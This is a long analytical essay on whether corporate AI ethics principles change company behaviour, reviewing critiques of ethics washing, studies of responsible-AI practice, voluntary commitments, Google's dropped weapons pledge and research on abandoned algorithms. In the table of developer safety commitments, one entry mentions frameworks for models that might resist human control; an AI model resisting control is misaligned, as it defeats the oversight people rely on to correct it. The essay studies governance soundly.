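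Green's account explains why people talk past one another, but it does not establish who is right. If a city and its claimants define fairness differently, they still need reasons to prefer one definition. Green accepts this and calls moral philosophy essential to improving technology. He warns critics not to give up the word "ethics" to companies, and warns philosophers that praising ethics in general may make the corporate version more credible.

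Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, argues that if companies find ethics so easy to abuse, something in the way academics practise it may be to blame. He suspects the problem is their focus on principles, dilemmas and theory. He also holds people who write lists of principles responsible for how companies use them, as one might hold engineers responsible for how people use their products.

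His alternative begins with the philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who served in the 1970s on an American commission on research with human subjects. Its members had very different religious and professional backgrounds. They usually agreed about what to do in a particular case, but began to differ when they explained their principles. Jonsen and Toulmin therefore wanted to revive casuistry, which compares a hard case with clearer ones and treats moral rules as general but open to exceptions.

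Van Maanen adds political questions adapted from the philosopher Raymond Geuss: Who does what to whom, and for whose benefit? When is the right moment to act? What makes the present arrangement seem legitimate? He also asks who should take part in answering. An official who asked these questions about the city's fraud software would have to think about the claimants and the contractor before looking at any test results.

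Casuistry has weaknesses of its own. The commission that impressed Jonsen and Toulmin also wrote the Belmont Report (1979), whose three principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) became a standard of research ethics, so its members evidently thought a list of principles was useful. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal accused the casuists of moving away from Christian morality as they examined ever more detailed cases. A company could choose flattering comparisons as easily as it chooses flattering principles. Van Maanen recognises that casuistry needs secure institutional support, which a company may not provide.

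*Against the Conflation of Corporate Strategy, Ethics, and the Politics of AI* (2023), a reply to van Maanen, questions whether ethics is the problem. One of van Maanen's own examples supports this doubt. He argues that persuading Amazon to make its Echo speakers less damaging to the environment would not solve the problem, because Google or another company would take Amazon's place. If so, the obstacle is competition, and case-by-case ethical reasoning would not overcome it any more than a list of principles would.

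### Pragmatism, power and "us-washing"

In *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024) try to move beyond the dispute over principles. They reject both "sociotechnical dogmatism", which trusts technology to solve society's problems, and "sociotechnical skepticism", which dwells on its harms. They recommend "sociotechnical pragmatism", which means judging a system in its setting and comparing it with the realistic alternative, often a bureaucracy with its own prejudices. They write that opposing AI "on principle" is "nonsensical in pragmatist terms".

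They illustrate some of the choices with a graph that has accuracy on one axis and fairness on the other. One system dominates another if it is better on at least one axis and no worse on the other. The systems that nothing dominates form the Pareto frontier. Nobody can make these systems fairer without making them less accurate, or the reverse, so the choice among them depends on what a community values.

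The graph would help a city that has already decided to rank claimants, but it leaves out the option of refusal, because a city that stops ranking them has no accuracy score to plot. However, Watson and colleagues do tell policymakers to be clear about their goals first. They also praise a 2023 study by Wang and others, which found that systems that make predictions about individuals have limits no redesign can remove. Evidence like that could lead a pragmatist to refuse a whole class of systems.

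Refusal on moral grounds remains in dispute. Someone who thinks it degrading to sort poor people by how suspicious they seem is objecting to one use of AI, not to all of it, and better results would not answer her objection. Watson and colleagues would presumably treat her view as a value for the community to weigh against others. They may be wrong to treat it that way, but they would not be dismissing it as nonsense.

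Mühlhoff (2025), in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, gives refusal a much more central place. He insists that ethicists make moral judgements, but only after critique, which means examining where their ideas about AI came from and whose interests those ideas serve. His model question is whether we want particular actors to be allowed to create a technology that affects us all in a particular way. A political community can answer no, which an engineer who has to apply a fairness principle usually cannot do.

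Mühlhoff criticises researchers who detect bias or measure fairness, saying that they provide a free service to industry and are not doing ethics in the ambitious sense. But Watson and colleagues cite a health screening algorithm that affected millions of Americans. Simulations suggested that correcting its racial bias would nearly triple the number of Black patients getting medical attention for chronic illnesses. Those patients have good reason to want the correction, even if industry gets it for free.

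Harcourt, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, worries that the critics are deceiving themselves. He coined the term "us-washing" for condemning AI as a way of excusing ourselves. He recalls a notice taped to a cash register at a railway station that told staff to "smile when you give change". He argues that people who managed workers this way should not be surprised to find themselves building chatbots that commiserate with the bereaved.

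His warning applies to refusal, because a city could reject the fraud software and still have clerks rank claimants by hand. But "us" spreads the blame very widely, since it includes the claimants as well as the city managers who ordered the software.

### Does a bad motive count against a principle?

Fairness is just as important when a company calls for it only out of fear of regulation, because the reasons for treating people fairly do not depend on who states them. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

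The motive is still useful evidence because it suggests how the company will interpret fairness when a generous interpretation would cost money. It may also explain why other principles are missing. A company's list of sound principles can mislead by omission if none of them concerns deciding not to build a system.

Bad motives may also reduce public regard for a principle. In *Rachel Ruttan on Business' Role in Eroding Sacred Values*, Gallagher interviewed Ruttan about seven studies of what happens when people see organisations promote "sacred" values, such as patriotism or racial justice, out of self-interest. Ruttan's paper is titled "Instrumental Use Erodes Sacred Values", which is what the studies found. If AI principles work similarly, a company that uses them cynically could make people care less about fairness, even though the case for fairness is as strong as before. This is uncertain,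 because privacy and transparency may never have been sacred to most people.

Bietti would look at the scope of the work people do when they do ethics for companies, rather than at their intentions, which she thinks it unhelpful to dwell on. A philosopher asked by a company to help correct a face recognition algorithm that works badly on Black faces should also be free to ask whether the police ought to use it. An outsider can check the philosopher's terms of employment for that freedom without guessing at anyone's motives.

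### Can critics do without principles of their own?

Munn lists justice among the terms that people define in incompatible ways, then offers "AI justice" as an alternative to ethical principles. If disagreement about a word makes it useless, his alternative is useless too. He could reply that AI justice would involve consulting migrants, children and other affected groups, and that penalties would enforce it. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that the main problem with ordinary principles was the lack of consultation and penalties, not their vagueness.

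A critic can hold a company to its own principles without endorsing any of them. If a firm promises privacy and then sells its users' data, someone with no opinion about privacy can still point out the contradiction. But the firm can remove the contradiction by deleting the promise. To keep objecting, the critic would then need a reason why selling the data is wrong.

The same goes for critics who prefer politics to ethics. In *Technology Ethics in Action*, Lily Hu compares tech ethics with the history of human rights and advises being suspicious of moral language that evades political battles. That suspicion may be justified, but a person who joins a political battle still has to decide which side deserves to win. By asking who benefits from a technology, as Van Maanen does, we can learn that a contractor gains and claimants lose, but whether that is acceptable is a moral question.

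Watson and colleagues make a similar argument against the most radical sceptics, who hold that all supposed facts are subjective and all social relationships are about power. Someone who believes this has no basis for calling any policy better than another. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that few people believe it. Green openly wants data scientists to pursue social justice, and Mühlhoff tells hesitant scholars to dare to make judgements. Both knowingly rely on principles, and they object that companies have chosen the wrong ones or put the wrong people in charge of them.

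### What would count against the critique?

The Biopolitical Philosophy blog post *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) calls it "ridiculous" to think that the capitalists behind AI might sincerely care about ethics. According to the post, they hire ethicists to rubber-stamp projects but refuse any change that would slow development or reduce profits.

Suppose one of these companies then makes an expensive change on its ethicists' advice. A determined critic can say that it only wanted legitimacy, and that the expense shows how badly it needed it. If the company had refused, the same critic would have called it indifferent. If the critic would interpret anything a company does as insincere, then its actions are not evidence of insincerity, and the critic has assumed the conclusion.

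Most critics allow more exceptions than this. Even the blog post says that companies "typically" hire ethicists for this purpose, and Bietti accepts that some companies are exceptions. A critic can make the charge testable by saying in advance which reform would change her mind. Defenders of principles should also say in advance what would change their minds, because they too can explain away any broken principle as a sign that companies need better ways to implement it.

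The word "legitimation" makes this question harder to answer. Almost any real improvement makes a system more acceptable, as it should. It is therefore nearly always true that a reform legitimises the system, and this doesn't show whether the reform was a mistake.

The critic has to show that people came to accept more than the reform justified. Claimants who hear that the city has fixed its software's bias against disabled people may also come to believe that somebody considered whether to rank claimants at all. Researchers could ask them whether they do. If they don't, the critic is wrong about that reform.

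### Could companies absorb refusal too?

Companies were learning from their critics long before anyone wrote AI principles. In *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (1999), the French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Eve Chiapello argued that profit alone cannot justify capitalism, so its defenders borrow justifications from elsewhere, including from its opponents. Some opponents made a "social critique" of poverty and exploitation, and others made an "artistic critique" of dull, regimented lives. French students and workers made both in the protests of May 1968.

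Boltanski and Chiapello compared management books from the 1960s and the 1990s and found that the later ones had taken up much of the artistic critique, with praise for creativity, autonomy and flexible teams. Many employees gained freedom at work but lost security, and for a time the social critique grew weaker.

Green describes a similar process in tech ethics, which he calls "corporatization." Companies adopt a diluted form of a movement's demands and present themselves as part of the solution. Movements are especially vulnerable when some of their members will work with companies and a technical fix can appear to meet the demand. The campaign against biased face recognition met both conditions, because some campaigners wanted more diverse training data and companies could supply it.

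A company can turn even a demand to leave a system unbuilt to its advantage, although this should be harder because no product can satisfy the demand. It can give up one product to win trust for the rest. Axon's 2019 promise about face matching made the company look restrained while it continued its research. A consultancy could sell reviews of whether a system should be built and hardly ever advise against building one. A bank could charge customers extra to deal with a person, so that only those who could afford it could refuse automation.

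Activists and scholars have developed practices of refusal and abolition largely outside tech ethics. Green also fears that calling this work tech ethics would give the corporate mainstream a radical reputation it has not earned. Bietti's broad sense of ethics would still include these practices, and it is hard to deny that refusing to build something can be a moral act.

Boltanski and Chiapello regarded absorption as only a partial defeat. Critics can force companies to justify themselves, and a company that has done so publicly may have to live up to what it said. If a city cancels its fraud software and the mayor boasts about it for years, claimants are still free of the software's ranking. The city's next purchase is a better test of what harm the boasting has done. Officials may ask again whether they need the system, or they may skip the question because everyone already considers the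 city ethical.

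## Do published principles change what companies do?

Most organisations that publish AI principles have nothing as definite to show as a mayor who has cancelled fraud software, so outsiders have to work out whether anyone inside behaves differently because of the principles. A strict test would compare what a company does with what it would have done had it published nothing, but hardly any researchers have managed this. Most have asked staff what they do or read company disclosures, and both methods can mislead.

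### What doctors have and developers lack

The lists of principles that AI companies publish look much like the four that medical students learn (respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice). Principles seem to work in medicine, but Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that the resemblance is misleading, because doctors have four kinds of support that AI developers lack.

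Doctors disagree about treatments, but they share the aim of serving the patient and owe her a fiduciary duty to put her interests before their own. A company's developers answer to its shareholders, and the person their system ranks may not even be the customer.

Medicine has also had a long time to learn from its failures. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, dealt with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. Respect for their autonomy came later. Abuses prompted some of the largest changes. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. The two largest computing associations also have codes, but Mittelstadt finds them short, theoretical and lacking in specific advice.

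Doctors treating patients follow hospital policies and precedents that committees have worked out over decades, and rarely reason directly from principles such as justice. Researchers have invented ways of building values into software, but they have tried them mostly in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker. Patients can also sue for negligence, and a medical board can revoke a doctor's licence, whereas a programmer expelled from a computing association can keep working.

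This explains why AI principles might fail but doesn't show that they do. Part of the comparison is also out of date, because the EU's AI Act gives some developers legal duties they did not have in 2019. But in most countries an engineer still needs no licence to build software that ranks benefit claimants. Mittelstadt would require a licence for developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with those who build face recognition for the police.

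### Adopting a policy and carrying on as before

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave a more general reason to doubt formal policies. Organisations adopt certain offices and procedures because outsiders expect respectable organisations to have them. If the procedures get in the way of the work, an organisation can keep them on paper and work separately from them. This gap is called decoupling. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) apply the idea to technology companies in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, quoting the 1977 account of "ceremonial activity" that "maintains appearances and validates an organization".

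Principles can become decoupled from practice without anyone being hypocritical. The executive who approved them may never learn whether they are applied, and each department may assume that another is applying them. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026), one product manager said that so many teams looked at a product before launch that he was "just trusting" his colleagues to have checked it. If his colleagues make the same assumption about him, nobody checks the product.

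Turning principles into law does not guarantee that companies will change what they do. The legal scholar Lauren Edelman found that American employers responded to vague anti-discrimination law by setting up new procedures, which judges came to accept as evidence of compliance even where the procedures did little for employees. Ahlawat and colleagues expect the same of AI law if it requires companies to have processes but lets them decide what those processes must achieve.

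### An experiment with a code of ethics

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the effect of a written code of ethics in *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?* They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios about matters such as collecting users' data, intellectual property and honesty towards customers. Only some participants saw the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, with an instruction to consider it. Their answers did not differ significantly from the others' on any scenario, among either students or professionals.

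The experiment would probably have detected a large effect, but with 168 participants it could easily have missed a shift of ten percentage points. Reading a code once before answering hypothetical questions is also very different from working for a manager who enforces it, and enforcement seems to matter. In a 2010 paper, Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño combined the results of many studies of unethical behaviour at work. According to Mittelstadt's account of the evidence, having a code had no discernible effect unless organisations built it into their culture and actively enforced it.

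Most of that research concerns ordinary workplaces, and a code for individual employees differs from a company's statement about its products. Still, the research gives a reason to expect little from a list of principles on a website, and somewhat more from one that managers use to decide whom to promote.

### Scoring the White House promises

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Under the commitment to test models by attacking them, for instance, a company could earn one point for using its own staff and another for bringing in outsiders. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and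 agreed 76% of the time. The whole team discussed their disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple bottom with 13%. Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and eleven of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 23%, because one of its tables awards Palantir full marks where the text gives it nothing.)

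These scores reflect disclosure as much as conduct. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so a company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about it scored zero for that. Only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to publish security details that could help thieves.

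Other points were easy to earn. The average score for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum for sharing information, since they all belonged to the same government consortium. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation. The scores could therefore be too low for some companies and too high for others.

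A harder problem is that the scoring has no baseline. Nobody scored the same companies on the same indicators before they signed, or scored similar companies that never signed. All 16 companies report what their models can do, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. If they are right, some of the highest-scoring companies had promised to do what they were already doing.

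None of the 30 indicators covers a decision not to build a system. The nearest covers whether a company reports the tests it used to judge whether a model was fit to deploy. Another gives companies credit for supporting the development of advanced AI to tackle problems such as climate change and cancer, which may well be worth doing but is still a promise to build. A company could get full marks without asking whether one of its models should exist, so these commitments closely fit the claim that AI principles presume automation should be improved rather than refused.

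### What 161 studies found inside companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Responsible AI is the usual industry name for the staff, tools and reviews that put principles into practice. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Most of this literature therefore records what practitioners say about their work, and most of those practitioners are in Western countries. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia.

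Practitioners describe progress. In studies from before 2023, many developers had not considered fairness relevant to their jobs, and those who tested for it often did so after a scandal or because a colleague happened to care. Later studies describe regular testing procedures, software toolkits and people with responsible AI in their job titles. Some employees now have targets for documenting how models behave. The researcher Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, which is more informative than comparing different people, and they too saw a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

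The obstacles have hardly changed. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies put other work ahead of responsible AI, and more than 120 find that even the people assigned to it often lack the training. More than 100 report that guidelines and tools are too general to use. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. Studies of finance, healthcare and recruitment found a clear form of decoupling, in which companies formally required fairness testing but seldom gave the job to anyone who knew how to do it.

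Some of the apparent progress may reflect whom researchers interviewed. Once companies create responsible-AI jobs, researchers recruit the people who hold them, and those people will report more responsible-AI work than an ordinary developer would have in 2019. Five of the review's nine authors also work at Microsoft, which sells AI and has a large responsible-AI programme. Their positive findings therefore call for some caution, though Deng and colleagues give at least as much space to the problems.

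It is also unclear how much of the change principles caused. Developers in Europe often trace their awareness to the EU's data protection law, and staff elsewhere get resources by warning managers about regulation or citing customer demand. Australian developers do mention their government's voluntary AI principles as an influence, so published principles probably have some effect. But the principles appeared alongside laws, scandals and a boom in AI products, and interviews cannot show how much each contributed.

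According to the review, companies increasingly consult the people who use their systems, but typically after settling the main features. Users can then usefully report faults, but they have little say in the basic design and even less in whether to build the system at all. This bears on the claim that AI principles presume automation should be improved rather than refused.

### Staff who can measure a harm but not stop a launch

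Ali and colleagues (2023) found that ethics staff at technology companies spent much of their time bargaining with product managers for resources and presenting ethics as a way to make a better product. Metcalf and colleagues had described "ethics owners" in much the same position a few years earlier. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people at eight American companies between February and July 2023 to find out what this bargaining achieved.

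Ethics work inside companies achieved most when nobody had to give anything up. Staff could usually measure a problem, because measuring it did not interfere with anybody's launch, but fixing it was harder. One team managed to add a fairness measure to the platform on which its company tested new features, then found that "having people take action on it" was a separate struggle. An applied scientist at a company with clear AI guidelines and a formal release procedure was brought in three months before a major launch and remembered the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

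Staff did win some arguments. On one generative AI product, the ethics team's main aim was to block certain sensitive requests. The product team refused because it considered the function exciting and easy to sell, but it accepted the ethics team's more cautious advice on other parts of the system, which presumably made the product safer for users.

Legal risk was the most effective argument. One interviewee said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any number of unhappy executives. A public crisis also helped, because it briefly gave ethics staff control over decisions they could normally only advise on. Without either, one fairness manager saw "virtually no way" to get a change made if it seriously hurt the product. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product", the basic first version that start-ups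 release.

Public pressure alone probably changes what companies say more readily than what they do. A communications team can issue a statement in a week, but repairing a model may take months and delay products that other managers want to launch. The pressure also tends to fade before the repair is finished, though it can still have lasting effects. One engineer developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content during high-risk periods, which led to a broader project on such content.

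Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026) are more critical in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*. The engineers they interviewed worried about harm and often wanted to prevent it, but could not turn that worry into decisions. They worked far from the people their systems affected, their managers rewarded speed, and checklists had replaced judgement. One said that all the concerns were valid but "none of them get raised". Vlasceanu and colleagues call this "compliance theatre" and conclude that more ethics training will not fix it.

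By contrast, many of the studies in Deng's review recommend more training. Both can be right, because engineers need to understand a fairness measure to use it properly, but may still lack the power to delay a launch.

### Do firms with principles behave better?

The survey by Smith, Mittelstadt and colleagues gives the most encouraging evidence for principles. It covered 303 people who work in or around product management and use generative AI. Respondents whose employers had responsible-AI principles were more likely to report each of eight responsible practices, with odds ratios from 1.8 for protecting private data to 7.1 for taking a course in responsible AI.

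If a quarter of the comparison group had taken a course, an odds ratio of 7.1 would imply that about 70% of people whose workplaces had AI principles had done so, which is nearly three times the share rather than seven times. Specific policies on generative AI had an even higher odds ratio, 14.4, for deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. That fits the older research on codes, since policies contain concrete instructions that principles usually lack.

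The survey cannot show that principles cause good practice. Executives who care about harm may both publish principles and pay for testing, and they might have paid for the testing without the principles. Respondents also reported their own practices, and only about half described their role as product manager. The practice most strongly linked to principles was taking a course, which does not itself change a product.

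Smith and colleagues also interviewed twenty-five product managers, and the interviews help explain why so few people feel able to stop anything. Engineers and ethics staff tend to see product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether a product goes ahead. The managers saw themselves as "guardrails" who apply standards that executives have set. They could protect private data or question a model's output on their own initiative, but they needed support from their superiors to delay a launch. If executives in turn leave the details to product teams, a company can have sensible principles but nobody who thinks it is their job to say no.

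### Does competition weaken ethics teams?

Frimpong (2026) argues in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* that competition weakens ethics review inside companies. He distinguishes ethics washing, which concerns a company's image, from "ethics suppression", in which a company has genuine reviewers but they lose influence as it hurries to release products. He cites the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team, and the resignations of prominent safety researchers at OpenAI. His other two cases are Meta and Microsoft.

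The idea that competition weakens ethics teams is plausible, and it matches what Ahlawat's interviewees said about the rush to add generative AI to products. But Frimpong worked alone from public documents, and his sample cannot show this effect. He chose only companies with both strong competitors and documented controversies, so he had no companies without them for comparison. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft, yet took the case as a sign that even mature systems are at risk. Counting Microsoft as at least a partial exception would have been fairer.

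A better test would follow the same companies over several years and record how often reviewers delayed or changed a product as rivals caught up. Companies have those records but rarely let outsiders see them.

### Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance

Google's AI principles are easier for outsiders to track, because they once included specific promises. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's drone work for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google told its staff in early June that it would not renew the contract. Less than a week later it published its AI principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

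Google gave up Maven before it had published any principles, so the principles did not cause that decision. Its employees caused both the decision and the principles, which fits Ahmed and Jia's argument that companies adopt principles partly to keep scientists who could easily work elsewhere.

Google's published principles seem to have influenced some of its later decisions. In October 2018 it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. Google may therefore have expected to lose the contract anyway, which makes it hard to tell how much the principles mattered. That December it said it would not sell general-purpose face recognition through its cloud service until it had worked through the policy questions.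 This looks more like real restraint, because competitors were already selling the technology.

The promises also left Google a lot of room to work with militaries and governments. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said from the start that the company would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and recruitment. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, and in 2022 Google became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Google told critics of the Israeli contract that the work did not include military uses relevant to weapons. Such statements are difficult for outsiders to check, because a customer can use the same rented computers for payroll or for choosing targets.

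On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and the senior vice-president James Manyika explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead". The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but do not rule out any type of product. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for advanced AI.

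Someone who holds the insincerity claim could argue that Google kept its promises while they were easy to keep and dropped them when the military market grew. The timing fits, but the promises lasted more than six years, and Google's leaders may have changed their minds about working with the military, as many people did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The episode shows more clearly that voluntary promises offer weak protection. Google could delete the list without anyone's permission, and people who had relied on it had no way to object before it was gone.

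### Other developers' safety commitments

Leading developers now make most of their promises in terms of safety. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between 2015 and July 2025, and found the word "ethics" or a related word in only 16. In 2024 alone, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times. Of the 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven used any form of the word "ethics". Word counts don't measure conduct, and a company could prevent many harms without mentioning ethics. But "safety" tends to suggest that a system might malfunction or fall into the wrong hands, so it is hard to use the word to object to a system that works as its owner intends.

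In one respect, though, safety commitments go further than most ethics principles. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set limits on the risks they would accept from their most advanced models. If they could not keep a model within those limits, they promised "not to develop or deploy" it at all. The presumption claim does not fit that sentence. What matters is whether the companies would keep to it, and their record since then is mixed:

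| Developer and date | What it did | Effect on its commitments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones | Weakened |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them | Kept |
| xAI, May 2025 | Missed its own deadline for a finished safety framework, which it published in August | Kept late |
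| OpenAI, July 2025 | Applied its safeguards against biological misuse to ChatGPT agent as a precaution | Kept |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks, and extended its framework to models that might resist human control | Tightened |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind | Weakened |

Before relaxing a safeguard under this change, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, say so publicly and judge that it was not making matters much worse. These conditions are better than nothing, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause also makes one company's standards depend on the behaviour of its least careful rival.

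Anthropic's change matters most here because its old promise was one of the clearest cases of a developer saying in advance when it would stop. The company argued that pausing alone would help nobody if less careful competitors carried on. This familiar argument, that someone else will build it anyway, is stronger here than in most places because Anthropic can name the rivals. But those rivals already existed when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to stop that lapses whenever competitors keep going would rarely stop anyone. Anthropic replaced it with regular public reports on risk and a narrower commitment to delay development under certain conditions, one of which is that it is ahead of its competitors.

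That same week Anthropic kept a different commitment. The Pentagon wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human control. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million and perhaps other customers who did business with the military.

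Anthropic's refusal is good evidence against the insincerity claim, at least for one company and two uses, because a company that never meant to keep its principles would probably have given in. Self-interest may have played a part, since the refusal was popular with many of Anthropic's staff and customers. The limits were also narrow, and the company was willing to support most other military work. But they were specific enough that both sides knew what Anthropic was refusing. A general promise to develop AI responsibly would have given its negotiators much less to rely on.

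## What leads organisations to leave a system unbuilt or withdraw it?

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow two uses of models that it had already built and continued to sell. Decisions not to build a system, or to withdraw it entirely, are a more direct test of whether AI principles presume that automation should be improved rather than refused, because principles that left room for refusal should sometimes lead to it. Such decisions are hard to study because organisations seldom publish anything about products they did not build.

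### Ninety-one abandoned systems

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, distinguish between non-development, where an organisation decides not to build a proposed system, and abandonment, where it decides to stop building or using one. They read roughly 160 academic papers, industry reports and news articles and sorted the reasons for both into six groups: ethical concerns, feedback from stakeholders, problems during development, organisational dynamics, lack of resources, and legal concerns.

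Chappidi and Singh then looked for real cases in the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. In October 2025 it had 2,109 entries. They searched the descriptions of how organisations had responded for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped", and found 143 entries. They discarded 52, some because no AI system was involved and others because the organisation had only altered its system or brought it back. That left 91 abandonments between 2016 and 2025, about 4% of the database.

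Organisations abandoned 85% of these systems after deploying them, and only 5% at the proposal stage. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions, most often concerns about discrimination or about privacy and security (41 cases each). Stakeholder feedback, such as a public outcry or criticism from campaigners, contributed to 48, legal concerns to 38 and development problems to 26. Lack of resources appeared in four cases and organisational dynamics in three. (A summary table in the paper gives slightly lower figures for feedback, law and development, and ten cases for organisational dynamics.)

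Chappidi and Singh surveyed people who commission, build or monitor AI. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned systems, and five more that went ahead although the respondent thought the organisation should have stopped. Development problems contributed to all 12 abandonments. For example, teams could not collect the data they needed or reliably check the system's answers. Only three respondents mentioned ethical concerns, and each gave other reasons too. One team had planned software to identify high-risk labour operations. The team worried about discrimination, privacy and the loss of human control, but it also could not measure what it wanted to predict, and the stakeholders it consulted advised against building the system. It is unclear whether the ethical concerns alone would have been enough to stop the project.

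None of the five respondents whose projects continued gave an ethical reason for stopping. One had warned a client that software for extracting lease details might invent them, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

The database and the survey are biased in opposite directions. A system usually enters the database after somebody has publicly complained about it, and journalists can report a protest more easily than a budget meeting. The database therefore probably overstates the importance of ethics and understates the importance of money. The survey includes several internal tools that hardly anyone would object to on moral grounds, such as one that summarised notifications for software engineers. Most of its abandoned projects ended before they could hurt anybody. Respondents may also have found it easier to report that the data were poor than that the idea was wrong.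 With only 12 abandonments from a self-selected group, the survey can show that projects end for mundane reasons, but not how often.

Chappidi and Singh counted an ethical concern if it contributed to the decision, whoever raised it and whether or not it came from a written principle. A company may drop a chatbot because its users are furious, without consulting its principles or even having any. The 81 cases in the database therefore do not show that ethics frameworks lead to refusal. Better evidence would be a decision that followed a review under the organisation's principles, preferably before any outcry.

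Few of the surveyed organisations could have made such a decision, because most respondents reported no formal process for deciding whether to build. Chappidi and Singh also cite earlier research that found most responsible-AI toolkits assume the decision to develop a system has already been made. This supports the claim that ethics frameworks presume a system will be built, at least for the tools meant to put principles into practice.

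### How campaigns bring systems down

Outside pressure contributed to about half of the abandonments in the database. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined how that pressure works in 40 campaigns against algorithms, 16 of them outside the United States. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems. The campaigns tended to pass through six stages, although some skipped or repeated stages.

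| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | People learn that a system exists or does harm | A public report revealed that Pittsburgh had been trying out predictive policing for over a year |
| Diagnosis | Critics gather evidence | Home-care nurses in Missouri filled in assessments for 1,200 patients so that researchers could estimate the effects of a proposed algorithm |
| Dissemination | Critics seek a wider audience | Oregon decided to drop a child welfare tool within weeks of an Associated Press investigation |
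| Dialogue | The owner responds | An executive at an American eating disorder charity accused a critic of its chatbot of lying, then retracted the accusation |
| Decision | The owner repairs, keeps or abandons the system, or the law intervenes | A Dutch court ordered the government to stop using a system for detecting benefit fraud |
| Death | The owner deals, or fails to deal, with what the system leaves behind | British exam boards withdrew grades set with an algorithm and used teachers' assessments instead |

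The Dutch case closely resembles that of the city that ranks its benefit claimants. The court relied on the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights, not on a statement of AI ethics. But owners gave up most of the abandoned systems voluntarily, and court cases took years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before the state settled a case about its cuts to home care. New laws banning a type of system outright worked much faster.

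Johnson and colleagues identify seven factors that affected whether, and how quickly, organisations abandoned a system. The owner's published principles are not among them. Organisations abandoned consumer products sooner than systems that officials used on other people, often without those people's knowledge. Publicity and independent audits also contributed to withdrawals. Chatbots were easy to switch off, but officials who had built an algorithm into the benefits system had to train human assessors quickly when a court ruled against it.

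That absence is only weak evidence that principles made no difference. Johnson and colleagues worked from public documents, and few owners explained their decisions. Those who did usually cited the harm, and an internal review might have helped them recognise it.

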